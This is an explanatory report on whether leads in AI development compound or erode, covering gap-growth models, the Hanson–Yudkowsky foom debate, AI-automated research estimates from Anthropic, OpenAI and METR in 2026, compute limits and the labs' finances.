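# Whether Leads in AI Compound or Erode, and How Long Power Based on Them Can Last

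## What a lead in AI is, and the two expectations about it

A lead in artificial intelligence is the advantage that a company, country or group of developers has while its AI models can do things that nobody else's can. The frontier is the set of most capable models that exist at a given time, and the public frontier includes only models that developers have released. The actor with the most capable models is the leader, and an actor that reaches the same capability later is a follower.

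There are two ways to measure a lead. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference between them at one moment, in points on a test or index. One can change while the other stays the same, because the gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the pace of progress. If the frontier climbs ten points a year and a follower trails by six months, the gap is five points. If the pace then doubles and the follower still trails by six months, the gap doubles to ten points, even though the lag hasn't changed.

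People disagree about whether a lead in AI would last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes two expectations. The first is that rivals will invest and imitate until early advantages wear away, and only the speed is uncertain. The second is that advanced AI differs enough from earlier technologies that a leader could entrench its position for good. Historical evidence better supports the first. A companion essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cites Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, both of which rivals eventually wore down.

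### Where a lead can grow, and where it can leak

To make a frontier model, researchers first run experiments to find out which designs, data and training methods work. The developer then trains the model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until it predicts its training data well. Further training on conversations and problems makes the model useful. The developer then deploys it to users, who pay for it and produce data by using it.

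All of this consumes compute, the processing power that developers use to run experiments, train models and serve users. AI labs spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis of whether poorer labs can compete. A follower that learns an experiment's result without running it therefore saves on the largest item in its compute budget.

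A lead can grow at each stage because better models may help with the research, revenue buys more compute, and users supply data. Rivals can also narrow it at each stage by hiring the leader's researchers, reading its published papers, stealing its files, or collecting its model's answers, which anyone with an account can do.

People often treat three contests as one, though they have different leaders and followers. One is between frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have plenty of compute and hire from much the same pool of researchers. Another is between the United States and China, where the difference in resources is far larger. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Brookings reports that four American technology giants plan to spend $650 billion in 2026,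 compared with a little over $53 billion across three years for Alibaba. It adds that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption and integrating AI into the economy than about racing to build the most general system, so the two countries are partly competing for different things.

The remaining contest is between closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It differs from the contest between the United States and China, though the two are easy to confuse because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) describes how developers in both countries use open models to gain influence. Companies also switch between open and closed models. Baidu dropped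 its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, while Alibaba has lately leaned toward them and Meta has wavered. When a strong developer stops releasing its parameters, the gap between open and closed models widens even though no developer's technical knowledge has changed.

### A rule for the gap

The simplest rule is that a gap changes at a rate equal to feedback minus diffusion, times its size. In symbols, with *G* for the gap, *f* for feedback and *d* for diffusion:

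dG/dt = (f − d) × G

Feedback (f) is the extra ground the leader gains each year because it is already ahead, measured as a fraction of the gap. Diffusion (d) is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each year by copying or buying what the leader has found, or by hiring people who know it. If both rates stay constant, the gap after *t* years is its starting size times e^((f − d)t).

If a gap starts at 10 points, with feedback at 0.10 a year and diffusion at 0.24, the net rate is −0.14 and the gap halves about every five years, to 5 points after five years and 2.5 after ten. Sytsma uses the same net rate to illustrate a technology gap that closes naturally. If feedback is 0.24 and diffusion is 0.10, the gap doubles about every five years, to 20 points and then 40.

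Under this rule, the size of the initial lead does not affect whether it lasts. A one-point lead growing at 0.14 a year overtakes a ten-point lead shrinking at the same rate in a little over eight years.

The rule leaves out any advantage that doesn't depend on the gap, such as a bigger research budget. Suppose the net rate is −0.14, but the leader's budget adds 1.4 points to the gap every year. The gap then settles at 10 points, where the 14 percent lost each year equals the 1.4 points added. A steady gap may therefore mean only that the leader's continued spending offsets a great deal of copying.

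### Good's machine and the 2008 debate

The idea of strong feedback is older than the AI industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

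Good, however, was comparing machines with people. His argument doesn't explain why one builder of machines would leave another behind. If every builder had the improved designs, all of them would speed up together. To conclude that fast progress leads to a lasting lead, one must also assume that the improvements stay with whoever made them.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly debated that claim in a series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very rapidly.) Yudkowsky began by arguing that science and technology had always built on themselves, but the human brain doing the work had stayed the same. An AI able to rewrite its own code, he argued, would improve the thing that makes the improvements. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends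 on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one but can run away if *k* is slightly above one. At 1.0006, the neutron output of a mass of plutonium can double in a tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky then argued that diffusion would be weak. AI projects in 2008 used incompatible designs, and programmers starting a new system didn't buy ready-made knowledge from other systems. Even two copies of the same program would in effect think in different languages if each formed its own concept of an apple. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to a system with different code. Yudkowsky expected the runaway process to begin before AIs understood AI theory well enough to trade improvements freely. Self-improvements, and the further gains that built on them, would therefore "stay local". In terms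 of the gap rule, he expected *f* to be large and *d* to be close to zero.

Hanson accepted that the AI sector as a whole might grow very quickly. He objected to "locality", the scenario's requirement that a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale become better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined (passage reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016). His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could be tools for making better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. It had a head start on the most powerful invention of the century and was using its tools to improve its tools, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones accumulate across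 a wide community of builders and users.

Hanson used the same reasoning to list conditions that widen the gaps between competitors or keep them small. The gaps widen when past wins help a firm win again, or when designs depend on a few crucial choices. They stay small when information leaks, when competitors share standards, or when they depend on one another's inputs. The pioneers of farming and industry were less dominant than those of earlier transitions, which Hanson attributed mainly to leakier information. *Foom Debate, Again*, a later post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, repeats the point that the gains spread more and more equally over the last three great jumps in growth.

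The debate rested on a disagreement about what AI progress consists of. One project can hardly get far ahead if systems improve mostly by accumulating content (knowledge and small, separable features) on a common architecture, but perhaps it can if progress comes mostly from a few deep insights into architecture. Hanson calculated that twenty insights that each double a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective. He thought even that would be nowhere near enough for a takeover, and he saw no evidence in AI research of so many large insights coming so close together.

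Yudkowsky's argument about sharing has held up poorly in the eighteen years since he made it. Most leading developers now build on variants of one design, the transformer. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, closely resembles the trade in learned content that Yudkowsky thought impractical. Epoch AI recounts that after OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, several other labs released similar models within months.

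Hanson's account fits this record better, but not completely. Epoch AI credits many of the most notable advances to the labs with the most compute, which looks less like the wide community of small contributors in his account. The record also doesn't settle the question of feedback, because Yudkowsky was describing an AI that does AI research, and human researchers made most of the progress since 2008.

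### Leaks as a fact of life, or as a policy failure

In early April 2023 a Google engineer circulated an internal memo titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". The newsletter SemiAnalysis published it in May (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), and Fortune (2023) identified the engineer as Luke Sernau. A moat, in Warren Buffett's usage, is a barrier that protects a business from competitors.

Sernau was responding to LLaMA, a language model from Meta whose parameters had leaked in March. Within weeks, outsiders had adapted it to follow instructions and run on a laptop. They used low-rank adaptation, a technique that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, often for about $100. Because these add-ons can be stacked, Sernau argued, many people's small improvements would outpace a company that kept retraining giant models from scratch. Sernau also argued that secrecy would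 not help while Google's researchers kept taking what they knew to competitors, and that few customers would pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. Sernau predicted that open models "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI's unless the company changed course.

Sernau's evidence was weaker than his forecast required. One of his main examples, a model called Vicuna, cost $300 to train and supposedly matched Google's Bard chatbot, but he conceded that the evaluation method was suspect. Vicuna also started from a model that Meta had paid to train, and learned from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. This shows that imitation had become cheap, but not that imitators could do without models to imitate. Patel and Ahmad, who published the memo, disagreed with it, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told The Verge that the memo was probably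 real but its conclusions were wrong. By 2026 open models had not overtaken closed ones. Epoch AI finds that they follow at a roughly constant lag, which counts equally against Sernau's forecast and the expectation that the leaders would have pulled away by then.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, took the opposite side in his June 2024 book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, could arrive as soon as 2027. He wrote that whichever country then reached superintelligence first would gain "a decisive economic and military advantage" (quoted in Lawfare). This is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

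Aschenbrenner held that a lead of months could be enough, according to the notes in AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness*. The gap between leader and follower depends on the pace of progress as well as the time between them. According to the same notes, superintelligence would compress a century of discoveries into a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary progress.

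Aschenbrenner, however, did not think the lead would last without protection. In his manuscript's chapter summaries, which BMann Consulting reproduces, he accuses American labs of all but handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. He and Sernau agree that knowledge leaks out of AI companies easily, but Sernau took this as a reason to stop relying on secrets, and Aschenbrenner as a reason to guard them much better. So the 2024 form of the compounding view assumes that somebody will limit diffusion, and no longer that diffusion is weak by nature.

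### What each side expects to see

Yudkowsky named some outcomes that would count against the theory. In one, programmers push an AI somewhat beyond human level and it keeps improving smoothly, with no explosion. In another, many specialised AIs trade skills, and only their economy as a whole speeds up. Hanson wanted to see lumpy innovations that made a large difference to performance, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Reasoning models are a plausible example. Epoch AI rates their gain in efficiency as much larger than that of most other innovations, but rivals copied them so quickly that even a large jump gave only a short lead.

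The two expectations differ most clearly over what happens as AI does more of the research. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that leaders' use of their own models to speed up research was perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing", and that it would probably become game-changing within a few years. If leads compound, the lag should lengthen as that happens, first between the leaders' unreleased models and everyone else's models. If leads erode, the lag should hold steady or shrink even while AI does most of the research, because followers soon get research tools nearly as good. A stable lag in the years before AI did much research is therefore weak evidence for either side.

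Test scores alone could also mislead. Sytsma points out that followers might match the leader's models and still fall behind in how widely they use AI and how much computing infrastructure they own. To show that a lead is eroding, one would have to find the gap narrowing in those areas as well.

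## How AI that speeds up AI research could widen a lead

I. J. Good imagined a machine that designs better machines. AI companies now do a limited version of this daily, with people still in charge. In this research feedback loop, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Whether the loop widens a lead depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next one and how soon followers get the same help.

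### One turn of the loop

Before releasing a new model, a developer can give it to its own staff. Research engineers can use it to write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. Research scientists can use it to suggest hypotheses, design experiments and interpret unexpected results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, divides the work this way. AI seemed to help most with engineering, especially coding. One participant from a frontier company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand environments for reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error), far more than he could have made himself.

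With this help, the staff can test more ideas. Some ideas lead to better algorithms, which get the same capability from less compute, and others lead to better ways to make training data. The developer uses the successful ones in its next large training run, and the resulting model can do more of the research than the last one. A failure at any point can hold up everything else, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For example, an undetected bug can spoil a training run even if the idea behind it was good.

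*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes this loop, in which AI improves only software, from two others, in which AI improves chip technology or helps to produce more chips. The software loop could run much faster because it doesn't require building new factories.

### When progress accelerates

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied the extreme case, in which AI could do all of the research, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked whether progress would then keep accelerating even if nobody added any chips, an outcome they call a software intelligence explosion.

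Two forces pull against each other. Better software makes AI researchers more productive, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to find. Economists describe the growth of ideas with an equation that includes both:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

*A* is software efficiency, or how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The faster ideas get harder to find, the larger the exponent β (beta) is.

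The ratio λ/β, called *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort, because the same chips can run twice as much AI labour. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises over time if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

In a simple case, λ is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If *r* is 2, the next doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research, but twice as much AI labour is working on it, so it takes a little over four months. If *r* is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research and has twice as much labour, so it again takes six months. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much research and takes a year, and the one after that takes two years.

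Eth and Davidson concluded from past improvements in algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which means an *r* above 1. The evidence is uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the one before, and going from six-month doublings to one-month doublings would take nearly four years. At 3.6, it would take about a year. At 0.4, progress would slow, and a six-month doubling would be followed by one that takes 17 months.

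Two other quantities matter as much as *r*. One is how far progress jumps when AI first takes over the research, before any compounding. The other is how much software can still improve before it reaches its physical or mathematical limits. Combining all three, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten years into one.

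These estimates are based on years when people did nearly all of the research and the supply of compute was growing, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress the researchers would have made with a fixed set of chips.

### How a fixed lag becomes a larger gap

If *r* is above 1, progress would speed up at any developer that automates its research. Each month of a leader's head start could then mean a larger gap in capability, though the leader wouldn't necessarily get more months ahead.

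When progress speeds up, a leader's advantage in capability can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability six months after the leader. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's models are twice as capable as the follower's, on whatever scale is doubling. If capability doubles every month, the leader is six doublings ahead, and the gap is 64-fold. In general, the gap is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time.

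The value of a 64-fold gap depends on what is being measured. If it is software efficiency, the leader could run 64 times as much AI labour of a given quality on the same number of chips. That would matter a great deal in a contest that depends on how much research or hacking each side can do, but much less for a task that the follower's models already do well enough.

The example also assumes that the follower will speed up on the same schedule as the leader, six months later. The lag grows as well if the follower stays slow, and shrinks if it speeds up sooner. Predicting the lag therefore requires knowing both how fast the leader is accelerating and where its acceleration comes from.

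### How much of the research AI does in 2026

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 2026), up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that someone gave Claude a broad request, Claude did most of the work, and a person then approved it. Anthropic based the estimate on 378 kinds of task, each rated monthly on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated), according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress. None of the work reached level 5.

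Claude also produced the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. Anthropic compared them with staff ratings and found that the two matched exactly 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35 percent of the time, so Claude was at least as consistent with staff as they were with one another. A larger problem is that the figure measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes.

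By OpenAI's count, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour by mid-August. An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its compute had grown a lot over the same period.

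An hour of an agent's running time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work. Among the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI judges that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but it doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these counts.

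Planning and judgment are harder to measure than coding. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of them, "experimental taste", which means choosing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions. It has eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested can only describe experiments. A second AI, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results, so a model can't score well just by being good at programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

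Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same AI coder. The best human attempt at each problem served as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the chip time to reach a comparable score. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

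Their other measure, the quality of the models' final results regardless of the compute used, shows no such acceleration. It doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. So models had become much quicker at reaching good answers, but the answers were improving no faster than before. The problems also had quick feedback and clear scores, and the models worked with one chip, a tiny fraction of the computing power a frontier company has. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns that a model might do well on textbook problems of this kind and still be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms that frontier companies use.

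Between August and October 2026, a small METR team also tried to measure the pace of progress directly by studying Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team examined test results for released and unreleased models, records of compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

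The main public evidence is a trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score. Globaia reports that Anthropic's best models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. A rival six months behind would have trailed by about 7.5 points at the earlier pace and would trail by 14.5 at the later one. The effect in the 64-fold example seems to be happening already, on a smaller scale.

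The estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica, the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of METR's judgment on trust.

### Why ten times the labour isn't ten times the progress

Research speeds up less than AI labour grows, partly because AI can't yet do some of the tasks. Toner and colleagues describe this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20 percent at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. If AI did the 80 percent ten times as fast, research would go about 3.6 times as fast, because the human work would take up most of the time. Workshop participants who expected a modest effect thought that AI would remain unable to do some of the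 work, or that people would keep finding new kinds of work that it couldn't do.

Compute for experiments is another limit, because researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works through what this implies for the METR estimate. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must become perhaps two to three times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, the speed-up in algorithmic progress is the square root of the speed-up in labour. Doubling the overall pace then takes four to nine times the labour.

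If every agent-workday were as good as a human one, OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would mean about four times the labour, counting the human's own. By the same square-root rule, algorithms would then improve only twice as fast. Even that estimate is generous, because many agents working at once can't replace a single researcher who thinks four times as fast.

Estimates differ on how much AI would have to speed up labour to double overall progress. Anthropic claimed that it would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes this to mean a roughly 40-fold speed-up in labour. Redwood thinks a fivefold speed-up would be enough. If so, it is quite plausible that the doubling METR reported was mainly due to AI, whereas Anthropic's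 estimate would make it hard to attribute mainly to AI.

Measurements of the labour speed-up don't settle the matter. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants typically said that AI tools tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some colleagues disagree. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were reporting about a 12-fold gain from its internal models.

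There is good reason to be wary of what people say about their own speed. In an early 2025 METR experiment, open-source programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later round, METR (2026) estimated that returning participants took 18 percent less time, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefited most may have dropped out of the study. The models were also older, and the programmers weren't building frontier AI.

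### Scarce compute

Critics of the explosion scenario argue that a shortage of compute will stop it. If a company has ten times as many good ideas but no more chips to test them on, most of the ideas will have to wait. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A company whose researchers have become more productive also has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. After accounting for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80 percent. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but the compute used for experiments is a separate quantity.

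The best reply is that better research can reduce the need for compute. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute each experiment needs, and an AI that picks experiments well needs fewer of them. TasteVal measures this skill as experimental taste, where a researcher with twice as much taste reaches the same result in half the chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios. The model's probability that improving taste alone could sustain runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. The higher figure assumes that results from one chip carry over to frontier research and that a trend less than a year old continues.

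According to Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, though its view changed several times during the study. OpenAI's experience suggests that compute is still in constant demand. In August 2026 the company restricted its Astra models to more secure systems, and the compute going to them in one class of training and experiments fell by 59 percent in a week. OpenAI reports that other models took up about 85 percent of the freed compute, so researchers evidently had other uses for it ready.

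Even if scarce compute slows the whole field, it may help a leader that has more of it. Under Tadepalli's exponents, a developer with the same labour and ten times the research compute would improve its software about 2.8 times as fast. Automation increases that advantage because agents run on compute too. Once agents do nearly all of the work, ten times the compute supports ten times the experiments and ten times the labour, so software improves about ten times as fast. Scarce compute is therefore a much better argument against an explosion than against a growing lead, at least where the leader can afford far more chips than its followers.

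### Ideas that get harder to find

The other factor that slows progress, already included in *r*, is that each further gain takes more effort as researchers use up the easier ideas. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up those ideas faster. A company's human workforce grows at much the same rate as before, so AI has to provide ever more labour to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore thinks doubling the pace may now require about ten times the labour, up from the four to nine times it would have taken at the start.

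If the supply of AI labour can't keep up with this, a burst of progress fades. The leader may keep what it gained during the burst, but the gap stops widening and followers can work on closing it. If the supply does keep up, each gain provides enough AI labour to produce the next.

The 2026 data fit both a one-time doubling in the pace of AI progress and gains that keep feeding back into research, and METR can't yet tell which is happening. According to Globaia, the AI Futures Project's model gives about two years' worth of progress in 2027 if the doubling was a single jump and the new pace holds, and four to five years' worth if the feedback continues. A six-month lag would equal a year of progress at the earlier pace in the first case and more than two years in the second.

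Toner and colleagues found that new evidence may not bring the two camps to agree before the outcome is clear. Someone who expects an explosion sees each remaining obstacle as a problem that better tools will soon fix. Someone who expects a plateau thinks that AI has automated the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so rapid progress on those tasks brings the next obstacle closer. That workshop took place in 2025, before Claude led even 1 percent of Anthropic's research. The figures since then are evidence against the view that AI would remain a minor aid, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it can choose a company's research direction.

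### Followers have AI too

Followers can also use AI for their research, and many of the best models are for sale. A developer whose own models are mediocre can pay for a better one and use it to write code and plan experiments, which speeds up its research even before its own models catch up.

A simple calculation shows how much the timing matters. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and then doubles its pace. The table gives the gap and the lag a year later. The gap is measured in months of progress at the old pace, and the lag is the time the follower will need to reach the level the leader has by then.

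| When the follower doubles its pace | Gap after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18 months of old progress | 18 months |
| Six months after the leader | 12 months of old progress | 6 months |
| At the same time as the leader | 6 months of old progress | 3 months |

A follower that relies on its own models speeds up six months after the leader, when those models reach the level at which the leader sped up. It stays six months behind, but the gap in capability doubles. If the follower has equally good research tools from the start, the capability gap stays constant and its lag halves. In that case, the research feedback loop doesn't help the leader pull away, however strong it is.

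However, Toner and colleagues found that researchers at frontier companies often start working with new models before their public release. They add that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer as automated research becomes more important to its competitive position. Some companies also withhold models as a policy. If the leader uses each model privately for two months before selling access to it, the follower in the example speeds up two months late. After a year, the gap has grown from six months of progress at the old pace to eight, but the lag has still fallen from six months to four, which is a smaller drop than if the leader had shared each model immediately.

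Anthropic's internal models seem to be well ahead of those it sells. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is another name for the research feedback loop.) The steady acceleration appears only when one includes the unreleased models. An outsider who tracks only public releases would therefore underestimate both the leader's pace and its lead.

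Access to the same model also doesn't give a rival the same amount of AI labour. The median OpenAI researcher uses $600 worth a day at the company's public prices. A rival that matched this would pay about $150,000 a year per researcher, while OpenAI pays only for the computing. A rival with little money will therefore run fewer agents. It also can't buy the leader's private code, past experiments or staff who know how to use the tools.

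Anthropic's acceleration may partly reflect catching up with other companies. When METR added other companies' models to its trend, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. According to Globaia, METR gives two possible explanations. Earlier models from other companies may have been more closely tuned to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low. Or Anthropic may have trailed the frontier in 2025, in which case 1.4 is more accurate and some of Anthropic's rapid progress was catching up.

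Anthropic's redactions also suggest that a company would struggle to keep the gains to itself if the details got out. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The head start comes partly from having the better model and partly from knowledge that rivals could use as soon as they learned it.

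## How revenue becomes more compute and a stronger next model

Agents and experiments both run on compute, so the research feedback loop costs money. A better model helps cover that cost because customers pay to use it and its success attracts investors. The developer spends the money on compute for more experiments, a larger training run and service to more customers, and the next model is better again. The technology industry calls this kind of loop a flywheel. New customers also supply data, which may improve the next model too.

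### The loop as a budget

Next year's compute budget comes from two sources:

compute budget = operating surplus + outside capital

Operating surplus here means revenue minus salaries, marketing and every other cost except compute. Outside capital is new money from investors, lenders or a parent company. A company can pay out its surplus instead of reinvesting it, and in RAND's model, the share that the leader reinvests is one of the conditions for a lasting lead.

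Only the compute that goes to experiments and final training improves the next model, so the share that goes to serving users matters. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* made public OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which list $17.2 billion in payments to Microsoft, whose data centres OpenAI used. About 62 percent was for research and development and 35 percent for serving customers. Zitron thinks the research and development share mostly paid for training models. Experiments probably took more of it than final training did, as is usual at AI labs. Epoch AI finds that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can learn from the leaders' findings, spend much more on experiments than on final training.

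Anthropic's split leans further toward research. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports. If all of that was compute, it came to about 27 percent of the total. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research compute, but this is more than the whole compute bill and probably includes salaries.)

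### Two companies, with and without equal access to capital

Suppose company A has four times the revenue of company B. Each spends 30 percent of its revenue on compute to serve customers and uses the rest of its compute for experiments and training. The table compares A with B when investors favour A and when B can raise as much money as A.

| Billions of dollars | Company A | Company B, raising little | Company B, raising as much as A |
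|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Operating surplus | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Outside capital | 28 | 3 | 28 |
| Compute budget | 40 | 5 | 30 |
| Compute for serving customers | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Compute for experiments and training | 34 | 3.5 | 28.5 |

When investors favour A, it has nearly ten times B's research compute but only four times B's revenue, because revenue both adds to A's surplus and helps it attract investment. If A and B raise the same amount from investors, A has only 1.2 times B's research compute. In Tadepalli's model, with equal labour, A's software would improve nearly three times as fast as B's in the first case but only 8 percent faster in the second.

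Equal access to capital keeps B close to A only while that capital is large compared with sales. If revenue and costs at both companies quadruple and each still raises $28 billion, A will have $52 billion for research compute and B will have $30 billion. A's research compute budget grows from 1.2 to 1.7 times B's, even though the ratio of their revenues hasn't changed. Revenue would therefore matter more in a mature industry that covered its costs from revenue.

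### The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. With this filing and OpenAI's leaked accounts, we can fill in the budget for both companies. For OpenAI, the table uses the payments to Microsoft as the compute bill. This is probably close, because Epoch AI reports that the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026 is about triple its 2025 budget.

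| Billions of dollars | OpenAI, all of 2025 | Anthropic, April–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.1 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Costs other than compute | 16.8 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Operating surplus before compute | −3.7 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| Compute | 17.2 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| Operating profit or loss | −20.9 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

OpenAI would have made an operating loss in 2025 even if its compute had been free, so outside capital in effect paid for all of its compute. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*, the company ended the year with about $25 billion in cash, enough to cover a little over a year of operating losses at the 2025 rate, and then raised $122 billion in March 2026 from investors led by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Its revenue and spending have both grown quickly since then. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted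 losses widen*, reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That loss was about 1.1 times revenue, down from 1.5 times in the previous quarter.

Anthropic's second quarter of 2026 is the best example so far of a cycle in which revenue from current models pays for the next ones. Parekh (2026) calculates in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, that the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue early in 2025. By that second quarter it spent 48 cents, and revenue covered all its costs, including research on future models.

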